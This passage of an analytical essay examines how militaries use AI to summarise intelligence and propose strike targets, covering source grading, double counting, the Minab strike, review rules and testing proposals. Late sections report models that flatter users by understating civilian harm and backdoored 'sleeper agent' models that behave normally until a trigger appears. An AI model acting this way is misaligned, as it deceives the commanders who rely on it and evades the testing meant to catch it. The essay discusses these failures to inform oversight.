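The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality and age of their sources, including possible deception, and to separate information from assumptions. They must assess plausible alternatives and acknowledge significant contrary information. The invented situation report on the vehicle read "Launcher detected 11 km north of crossing, supported by signals and human reporting." If the corrected 65% is right, a version closer to the directive might read:

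"A vehicle photographed at 09:40 today under trees 11 km north of the crossing is likely a launcher. The main alternative is a tanker truck. Our confidence is low because haze and leaves hide half the vehicle. Nobody has linked this vehicle to a radio intercept from yesterday evening or to one informant's report from three days ago. A radar image would help distinguish a launcher from a tanker truck."

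This is nearly five times as long, which is a burden for an officer with forty items to read. The directive lets analysts adapt the standards to a product's purpose and deadline, so a unit could reserve this length for objects that someone may act on.

Under a lesser-known rule, recurrent products, such as daily crisis reports, should note any change in a judgement. A model that drafts each day's report from scratch may write "likely" on Monday and "very likely" on Tuesday without any new evidence. Software could compare the two reports and prompt the analyst to explain each change.

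### Grades from A1 to F6

NATO forces also grade each piece of information with a letter for the source and a number for what the source reported.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
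| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An improbable rumour from a usually reliable informant gets B5. F and 6 mean that nobody has enough information to judge the source or the claim, respectively, so they are not the worst grades. A new informant starts at F.

A detector could have a letter too, but the letter would have to vary with the conditions. The same software might rate a B on bare ground, a D in snow and an F in a country where nobody has yet checked its detections. The number would depend on how well a particular detection fits the other evidence, which an image model cannot assess.

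Grading a language model this way makes less sense, because it has not observed the launcher. The grades should stay with the patrol and the farmer whose words it condensed. If the patrol's sighting is B3 and the farmer's account is F3, a sentence based on both should show both grades, because an average would be meaningless. In the cargo-ship incident that Lillis and Cohen reported, grades on the manifest and the intercepts would have been more useful than one grade on the finished report.

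A grade of 1 is the easiest to give by mistake because it requires confirmation by other sources, and a second copy of the same report can look like another source.

### Three reports, or one report three times

How much a confirmation is worth can be calculated with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A report triples the odds if it is three times as likely to appear when there is a launcher as when there is none. Three independent reports of this kind give

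1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a 75% chance. But if the second and third reports merely repeat the first, they would have appeared whether or not there was a launcher. Each then multiplies the odds by 1:

1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 1/3

The evidence supports a 25% chance, but a commander who sees three agreeing reports and takes them as independent will put it at 75%.

Reports are independent in this sense if, once you know whether the launcher is there, reading one doesn't help you predict what the others will contain. Reports from different authors, agencies or sensors are not necessarily independent, as the Scud hunt showed.

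Often nobody knows whether a report is a copy. Suppose a source reports a launcher 60% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't, which gives the factor of three. Suppose also that each later report has an even chance of repeating the first. The probability that the second report agrees with the first is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if there is a launcher, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if there isn't. The second report multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, and two such reports raise the chance only from 25% to 37%. An analyst with half an hour may do better to check whether the later reports were copied than to look for a fourth.

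### Fifteen thousand confirmations of a guess

Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud's AI work whom U.S. Central Command (2023) hired as an adviser, has described how a search can create a false appearance of agreement. In his example, someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have a military connection. He asks an AI system for evidence that he is right. Within seconds it returns 15,000 apparent confirmations, but the house may still be the wrong target.

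The example comes from the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-linked news site, which credits the Fars news agency and dates Moore's interview to the night of the Republicans' election defeat. It does not name the outlet that interviewed him, and the original seems hard to find. Iranian state media also have an interest in criticising American targeting, so Moore's exact words are uncertain. However, his argument doesn't depend on the exact wording, and the scenario is hypothetical.

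The system in the example does what the user asked and leaves out whatever doesn't fit, without needing to invent anything. The Iranian article itself adds that many of the 15,000 items could go back to one original source. If they were treated as independent, even items that each raised the odds by just 0.1% would together multiply the odds by 1.001 to the power of 15,000, or about 3.2 million, absurdly turning a 10% guess into a near certainty.

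A better test is to run the same search on houses that nobody suspects, such as ten neighbouring ones, and count the confirmations. If each of them also returned about 15,000 items, the result for the suspected house would be no evidence.

Language models could make the problem worse through sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), based on an interview with Katrina Manson, reports that the US military knows about this weakness but does not yet have a sufficient fix. An officer who asks "Is this a launcher?" may get a more balanced answer than one who asks "What shows that this is a launcher?", but a safeguard should not depend on a tired officer wording the question well.

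The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* call for contradictory information where it significantly affects a judgement. Software could automatically run a second search for it. For a house suspected of being a headquarters, the search would look for signs of a family home, such as children leaving for school every morning. The software should also list what it looked for and did not find. A lack of signals from the house is informative only if a receiver was switched on to detect them.

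### From a sentence back to the photograph

According to the Young Journalists Club, Moore wants people to be able to examine the chain of evidence and weigh independent sources before they decide. The simplest way to support this is to link every sentence in a summary to its source. Clicking on "human reporting" should open the informant's own report, with its date, not another summary of it.

A link only shows the supposed source of a statement. In the German experiment, the AI tool gave references and still got both trick questions wrong. Someone still has to read the passage, which takes seconds if the link opens at the right place. Searching the file for it can take longer than the officer has.

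Links alone also do not prevent double counting. For that, each original item could have an identifier that every later document inherits, as in this invented case:

| Document | Original items behind it |
|---|---|
| Detection on the map | Image 17 |
| Machine-written report | Image 17 |
| One-page brief | Image 17, informant report 4 |
| Assistant's answer | Image 17, informant report 4 |

A search would find four documents that mention a launcher, but software that counted identifiers would find two original items and could warn the reader that the image appears four times.

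Secrecy limits this method. Agencies protect their informants, and an ally may pass on a claim without revealing where it came from. If two countries pay the same informant, they may count him twice without knowing it. An anonymous identifier for him would help only if both countries agreed to share it. Identifiers also would not catch a mistake shared by separate items, such as two photographs of the same decoy.

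The date of the newest evidence for a label is more useful than the date of its last review. Staff reviewed the school building in Minab several times after 2019 without correcting its military label, so a recent review date would have been falsely reassuring. For a mobile launcher, the software could change "is at" to "last seen at" once the image is older than the time the launcher needs to leave.

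Separate sources and confidence ratings help only if people look at them. Manson describes an army artillery specialist who was sceptical of the AI at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. She thinks the speed of the process is making people less able to cross-check.

### A second model as checker

If people have too little time, another model can do some of the checking. It takes one sentence of the draft and the passage that sentence links to, and checks whether the passage supports the sentence. Given the patrol's original report, a competent checker should flag "two launchers in the area" as unsupported.

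How well one model can check another's draft depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose 50 of a draft's 1,000 sentences lack proper support. If the checker catches 80% of unsupported sentences, whatever their cause, 10 remain. But if half the mistakes have a cause that also makes the checker miss them, it catches only 20 (80% of the other 25), and 30 remain. Developers who test the checker with randomly planted errors could still measure an 80% catch rate and miss this problem.

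Two models can make the same mistakes because their makers train them on much of the same text and often reward confident answers. The same supplier may also provide both. A model used to check another needs the original items, because a summary may already contain the error. It should not see the first model's explanation, which might bias its answer.

False alarms also add work. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of the 950 sound sentences, it raises about 48 false alarms along with the 20 correct ones. Checking those 68 or so sentences instead of all 1,000 is still worthwhile for an analyst, provided nobody treats the unflagged sentences as verified.

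Checks that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A short program can compare the dates, numbers and coordinates in a summary with those in the source without interpreting any language. It would detect a change from one vehicle to two, though not the omission of the word "possibly".

### The checks added after Minab

According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a short article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike on the school in Minab. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened the rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

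Public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it can be independent of the military's own records. In June the Los Angeles Times carried a Bloomberg report on the idea of automatically comparing targets with sites such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. The Pentagon had just introduced a similar project using AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The school in Minab had a website that such a check could have found. In places that few people have mapped, a missing label would mean very little, and an enemy could register a weapons store as a clinic. The comparison can therefore give a reason to look more closely, but it can't settle what a building is.

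Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the authoritative database. If Maven flags a school and nobody changes the database, the next planner using another tool will still see the old military label. The analyst's 2019 remark was lost through the same kind of gap. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" and advises commands against relying on local databases.

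No published evidence shows that the new checks work. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many targets the checks have flagged or how many of those flags were right, and some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could lead to deadly errors. Flagging the Minab school now would prove little, since the developers knew about the school when they wrote the software. A fairer trial would mix several hundred buildings that have changed use, in different countries, with several thousand that haven't. The developers would not know which were which, and the testers would count both missed changes and false alarms.

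### What British decision-makers would trust

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of how to tell senior readers about AI's part in an assessment. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned it from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Over seven months the researchers interviewed people in the intelligence and assessment bodies, held focus groups and ran a tabletop exercise in which senior officials responded to AI-based intelligence.

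The officials had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to determine their causes. This is sensible, since "a vehicle is under the trees" is easier to check than "the crew is preparing to fire". They were also more willing to trust AI-based findings that other sources corroborated, provided those sources did not use AI and people could interpret them. But such sources may not be independent, because an analyst's note written without AI can still repeat what a colleague read in a machine-written report.

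Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could itself breach British standards, which require analysts to cover the available information comprehensively. They reason that people would miss patterns in so much data without AI.

Their first recommendation is standard wording for AI's limitations and guidance on when an assessment should mention AI. If analysts use AI for nearly everything, a general notice will soon mean nothing. Analysts could instead mention AI whenever the judgement would change without its contribution. Britain's public 2025 guidance on explaining uncertainty does not mention AI, though internal guidance may.

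They also recommend keeping the main text readable for non-specialists and making data on the system's performance and limitations available on request. This suits a minister with ten pages to read, but in the American map trial people missed information they had to ask for. A limitation that could change the decision therefore belongs in the main text, and only the supporting figures can safely be left for readers to request. For high-stakes meetings, the study proposes short, optional expert briefings just before the meeting. It also recommends assessing what training analysts need, training decision-makers, and setting up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems.

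The study is good evidence of what British officials said they wanted in 2023 and early 2024. It can't show whether getting it would improve their decisions, because the exercise tested how they responded to AI-based intelligence, and the interviews recorded opinions.

### Whether models can follow the standards

No government appears to have published a test of how well language models apply Directive 203 or the British yardstick to intelligence reports. The nearest evidence is civilian and mixed. Instructions to preserve doubt helped only partly in the experiment on hospital notes. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes research on systems that would measure their own uncertainty and state it to analysts, but it does not yet show that analysts would use such statements well.

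Some of the rules are easy for a model to follow and for a program to check. A program can detect whether a draft uses an approved term and whether a confidence level shares a sentence with a likelihood. It is much harder to establish whether "likely" was the right term or whether the alternative was a serious one. A model could fill in every field correctly and list a tanker truck as the alternative without having weighed that possibility. Like the ship report, such a draft would look more carefully checked than it was.

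A test therefore has to compare the terms with what turns out to be true. Of 100 statements that a model called "likely", between 55 and 80 should prove right. If only 40 did, the model would clearly have used the word too freely, because the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. The test only works on statements that someone can later verify, which rules out many of the most important ones.

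The agencies already have people who could run such a test. Directive 203 requires each agency to evaluate its products regularly against the standards, and it requires ODNI to prepare the findings of its own reviews for Congress. Evaluators could grade samples that include machine-drafted reports without being told which ones those are. They would also need to grade reports that people wrote unaided, because those may not follow the directive either.

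## Rules on testing, training and human review

Directive 203 sets standards for what intelligence agencies write, but not for how to test the software behind a report or how closely someone must look at a target before approving it. Other rules cover parts of this, but the best-known American one was written for weapons, and a program like Maven doesn't fire weapons.

### A directive for weapon systems

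*DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must also put the systems through rigorous verification and realistic testing, and the armed services must establish training and doctrine for them. But the directive excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On that wording, it covers a model that recognises launchers from inside a missile but not the same model when it marks them with yellow boxes on a map.

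There is a case for the exclusion, because planners also use weather forecasts and spreadsheets to choose targets, and a weapons directive can't sensibly cover every such tool. The Pentagon's general rules for buying and testing software also still apply. However, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the exclusion rests on the false assumption that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. In their view, such software narrows the choices before the commander sees them. In the example of the vehicle under the trees, the commander could choose between striking and waiting, but the model had already identified the vehicle as a launcher.

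The directive also binds only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones.

A revision may be coming, but it may not close this gap. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports on a Senate hearing held on 19 May 2026 about the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill. Senator Joni Ernst asked whether the rules were keeping pace with a drone programme whose requested budget had risen from $225 million to $55 billion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, answered that the framework "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. His examples were mine-hunting and missile interception. Both involve machines that act, so a directive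 rewritten around them could still omit software that only recommends.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of war applies to a target that software suggested. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The duty falls on people, whether the tip came from an informant or a model.

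The protocol's requirements depend largely on the word "feasible", which Britain defined on ratification as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A crew with a minute to act can do very little, but a planner with two weeks to study a fixed building can do much more. Software probably raises what the law requires of that planner, because checking the building against a public map used to take an analyst half an hour and may now take seconds. It is less clear whether a commander who has chosen to strike 1,000 targets in a day can plead lack of time, and I expect lawyers to disagree about it.

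The protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, is not serving a military purpose. This protects a school only if the person deciding on the attack knows about the doubt. In Minab an analyst had doubts but the planners apparently did not, so they had no reason to apply the presumption. The protocol also sets no numerical threshold, so it does not settle whether a 65% chance that a vehicle is a launcher is enough to justify an attack.

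Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but sets no other explicit limits on where AI may be used in targeting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. That could be true even if every statement the human relied on in deciding to strike came from a machine.

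Some international commitments mention decision support, but they are not binding. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It calls for testing throughout a system's life and training that reduces automation bias. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI, but such resolutions are recommendations.

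### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's priorities have moved towards speed. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, sent its senior leaders and commanders a new AI strategy. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), summarises the strategy, which sets new development timelines and calls for an "AI first" force. Responsible AI now includes using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military use, the issue in the dispute with Anthropic. The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion in procurement, but a model could meet both this criterion and the requirement on usage policies and still be badly calibrated.

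According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the military AI strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The board could presumably waive a testing rule that exists only in a Pentagon directive, but it could not waive an act of Congress. Anyone who wants a testing duty to last therefore has a reason to put it into law, and Congress has begun to do so. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 provides for a team that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models.

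### Three people for 378 uses

The Responsible AI Division, the office responsible for applying the existing principles, is small. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports GAO figures showing that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council where different parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

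The department reported 378 uses of AI to the GAO in February. That is 126 for each of the three people in the division, and would be about 38 each if all ten posts were filled. The comparison is a little unfair, because the services and agencies that build the systems do most of the work of applying the principles, while the division mainly supplies guidance. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials told the GAO they wanted more access to people who know that guidance.

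The GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the department's six principles. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying for a detector that will be used on new terrain and against new decoys. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations. This may be the best result in the survey, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked for them.

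These numbers can't be generalized to all 378 uses. The GAO selected the ten deliberately rather than at random, and some were at an early stage. Even in a random sample, if four of ten gave an answer, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither as of 22 October, according to a GAO representative. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that the GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on two older recommendations, about who does what in AI collaboration and who identifies the AI workforce.

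### What an approval is worth

Oliverio reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier, so the hearing was a poor source on how reviews actually run.

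Suppose that 10 of every 100 targets a system proposes are wrong. The table compares two invented reviewers.

| | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 86 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 4.4% |
| Routine reviewer | 89 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 9.2% |

The careful reviewer removes more than half of the errors, while the routine one leaves the list almost unchanged. Both sign off on every target that remains, so a commander who later receives the list cannot tell from the signatures how carefully it was reviewed. Both also satisfy a rule that requires only approval. By his own account, the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names was complying with such a rule.

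Human approval reduces errors only if the reviewer has evidence the machine has not already used, time to read it, and permission to refuse. An officer whose superiors shout for more targets has formal permission to refuse but little practical freedom to do so.

### Four recommendations from one institute

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target or recommended force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and the software would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning. Lawyers would review each system as a "means or method of warfare".

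The review requirement would take a lot of staff time, but it is not unreasonable. Three ten-minute reviews for each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 50 people. A force that has planned a campaign for weeks has time for that, but a unit hunting a launcher that will leave in five minutes does not. The requirement to review "carefully" is harder to enforce than the number of reviews, because the signed forms of the two reviewers in the table would look the same.

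Naming one accountable person addresses the common problem of everyone assuming that someone else has checked. But commanders already bear legal responsibility, and naming an officer who can't see the image or the age of the record would only decide in advance whom to blame. The rule would also need to give that person the right to see the original evidence.

Lawyers can do a legal review of a missile once and expect the next thousand to behave the same way. But the language models behind Maven changed during 2026, and a new model may express doubt differently. Lawyers therefore need to repeat the review after every significant update, which requires a definition of "significant". Otherwise, their approval will apply to a model that is no longer in use.

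The memo lists ways advanced models have failed in experiments and could plausibly fail in military use. An enemy might corrupt the training data. A model might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over important ones, or understate expected civilian harm because that is what its users want to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's second recommendation is to fund more testing now, before the framework under section 1533 is ready. Their third is to set purchasing standards that require systems to resist manipulation and follow their operators' intent, and their fourth is to train operators, commanders and technical staff on these failures.

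Purchasing standards depend on officials remembering what went wrong in earlier purchases. In an earlier review, officials at four agencies, including the Defense Department, told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases because their policies did not require it. One office could therefore sign a contract that gives it no right to test an updated model, and another could repeat the mistake a year later. The earlier experiments suggest useful contract terms, such as access to a model's internal probabilities and notice before the supplier changes the model.

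### Measures a unit could take itself

CSET addresses commanders more directly, with questions about scope, data, and how people and machines work together. These questions are useful because a brigade staff could ask them without waiting for Washington to act.

To check scope, the staff would ask whether the present setting differs in any important way from the training data, and whether anyone has defined what the tool is for. Scope is harder to check for a flexible assistant than for a detector, because the assistant will answer questions about fuel stocks and enemy intentions in the same tone, though the staff may have tested it only on fuel stocks.

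CSET distinguishes between poor, skewed and scarce data, which need different remedies. If drones fly mostly along main roads, detections will cluster there, and a model's summary of them may suggest that the enemy avoids forests. Better pictures of the roads would not correct this. Data on combat itself may be too scarce for a model, and CSET thinks traditional intelligence methods can then be more useful, because analysts can reason from a richer understanding of the situation.

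The third group of questions covers the operator and the software as one system with its own strengths and weaknesses. CSET also warns that organisations may rush decisions or assign too few staff to them because they overestimate the software's abilities.

It recommends five measures:

* Commanders should set criteria for when and where their forces may use a system. A brigade might let a detector suggest where to look next in any conditions, but allow its output to support a strike only by day, on bare ground and with a recent record of checks.
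* Operators should train on the system's limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination.
* Units should renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers.
* Each unit should have a responsible-AI officer who passes on new information and reports mishaps.
* That officer should record system flaws and user mistakes, as the services already do for other mishaps.

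The first measure is the cheapest, and it directly addresses the finding that detectors fail in unfamiliar conditions. The fourth looks optimistic while seven out of ten posts in the Pentagon's central division are empty. A unit would probably give the job to an officer who already has two others. Even so, it would help somewhat to have someone on site who knows, for example, that the detector was wrong twice last week.

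### The cost of checking

Hegseth made the opposing argument in a speech in January, saying that the risks "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as KJZZ quotes him. The claim is too broad to assess as stated, but there is a serious argument behind it. A launcher that escapes during a review may fire at a town. AI summaries must also be compared with the work of unaided people, who mistook tanker trucks for launchers in 1991 and misread an airliner's altitude in 1988.

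The trade-off can be written down. Let e be the share of proposed targets that is wrong, d the share of those errors that a review catches, and m the share of genuine targets that get away because of the delay. If a wrong strike costs C1 and a missed target C2, the review does more good than harm when

e × d × C1 > (1 − e) × m × C2

Suppose 10% of proposed targets are wrong, a review catches half of them, and a wrong strike is four times as bad as a missed genuine target. The benefit of review is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.20, which outweighs the harm as long as the review loses fewer than about 22% of the genuine targets. For a fixed building that loss is close to zero, so review is nearly always worthwhile. For a mobile launcher the loss might be 50%, which would make review do more harm than good. Hegseth's argument is therefore much stronger for some targets than for others, and a single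 rule for both kinds would be wrong for one of them.

Critics of bureaucracy have a point about reviews that become routine. If such a review catches only 5% of the errors, the left side of the same formula falls to 0.02, and losing even 3% of the genuine targets makes the review harmful.

Adding a second reviewer can reduce the number of errors caught. Two reviewers who each independently catch half the errors would catch 75% between them. But if each relies on the other and catches only 20%, together they would catch 36%, fewer than the 50% one attentive reviewer would catch alone.

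Checking doesn't always slow adoption, though. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", and the GAO similarly argues that soldiers adopt a system faster when they have good reason to trust it. The West Point cadets followed a well-tested adviser more readily than an untested one, which slightly supports this argument. I find it plausible for the first months of a system's use, but less so for a night when forty targets await approval.

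### Which proposals can be tested

Several of these proposals make claims that an exercise could check.

| Proposal | A possible test | A result that should count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of each target | Plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch | Reviewers catch few more than chance, or reject many sound targets |
| Operator training | Train a random half of a group, then give everyone right and wrong advice | Trained operators reject all advice more often |
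| Renewed certification | Repeat the test after each change of model or theatre | Scores fall and the unit keeps its certificate |
| Readable reasoning | Alter a key piece of evidence and see whether the explanation and the answer change together | The answer changes but the explanation does not mention why |
| Incident reporting | Compare reports with errors the organisers know about | Most known errors never appear in a report |

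Airport security already uses a version of the first test, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans and records whether screeners notice. A military version would need a reliable way to remove each false target, so that an invented launcher is never passed to an aircraft. Running the test in exercises or on a separate copy of the system would be safer. Incident reports also need careful reading, because a unit that files many of them may have worse software or may have officers who report problems more honestly.

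Acceptance tests of the software need many reports to show that serious errors are rare. If a system makes a serious error in 1% of its reports, the chance of seeing none in 300 reports is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A buyer who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% needs roughly 300 reports without a serious error. For a rate below 0.1%, the figure is about 3,000. The reports must resemble those the unit will produce, and the count starts again when the supplier replaces the model.

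Deliberate sabotage is even harder to detect through testing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has altered to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Passing any number of tests does not rule this out if none of them contains the trigger. Controlling who handles the model and its training data protects better, as does a second source of evidence that does not depend on the model.

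The proposal to name an accountable person is the hardest to test, because its effects might take years to appear and armed forces don't fight comparable wars with and without it. Exercises could still give some indication if half the teams had a named officer and the organisers counted how often anyone on each team opened the original evidence before approving a strike. Congress can also ask for such figures from real operations. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. A good first question would be how many proposed targets reviewers rejected.
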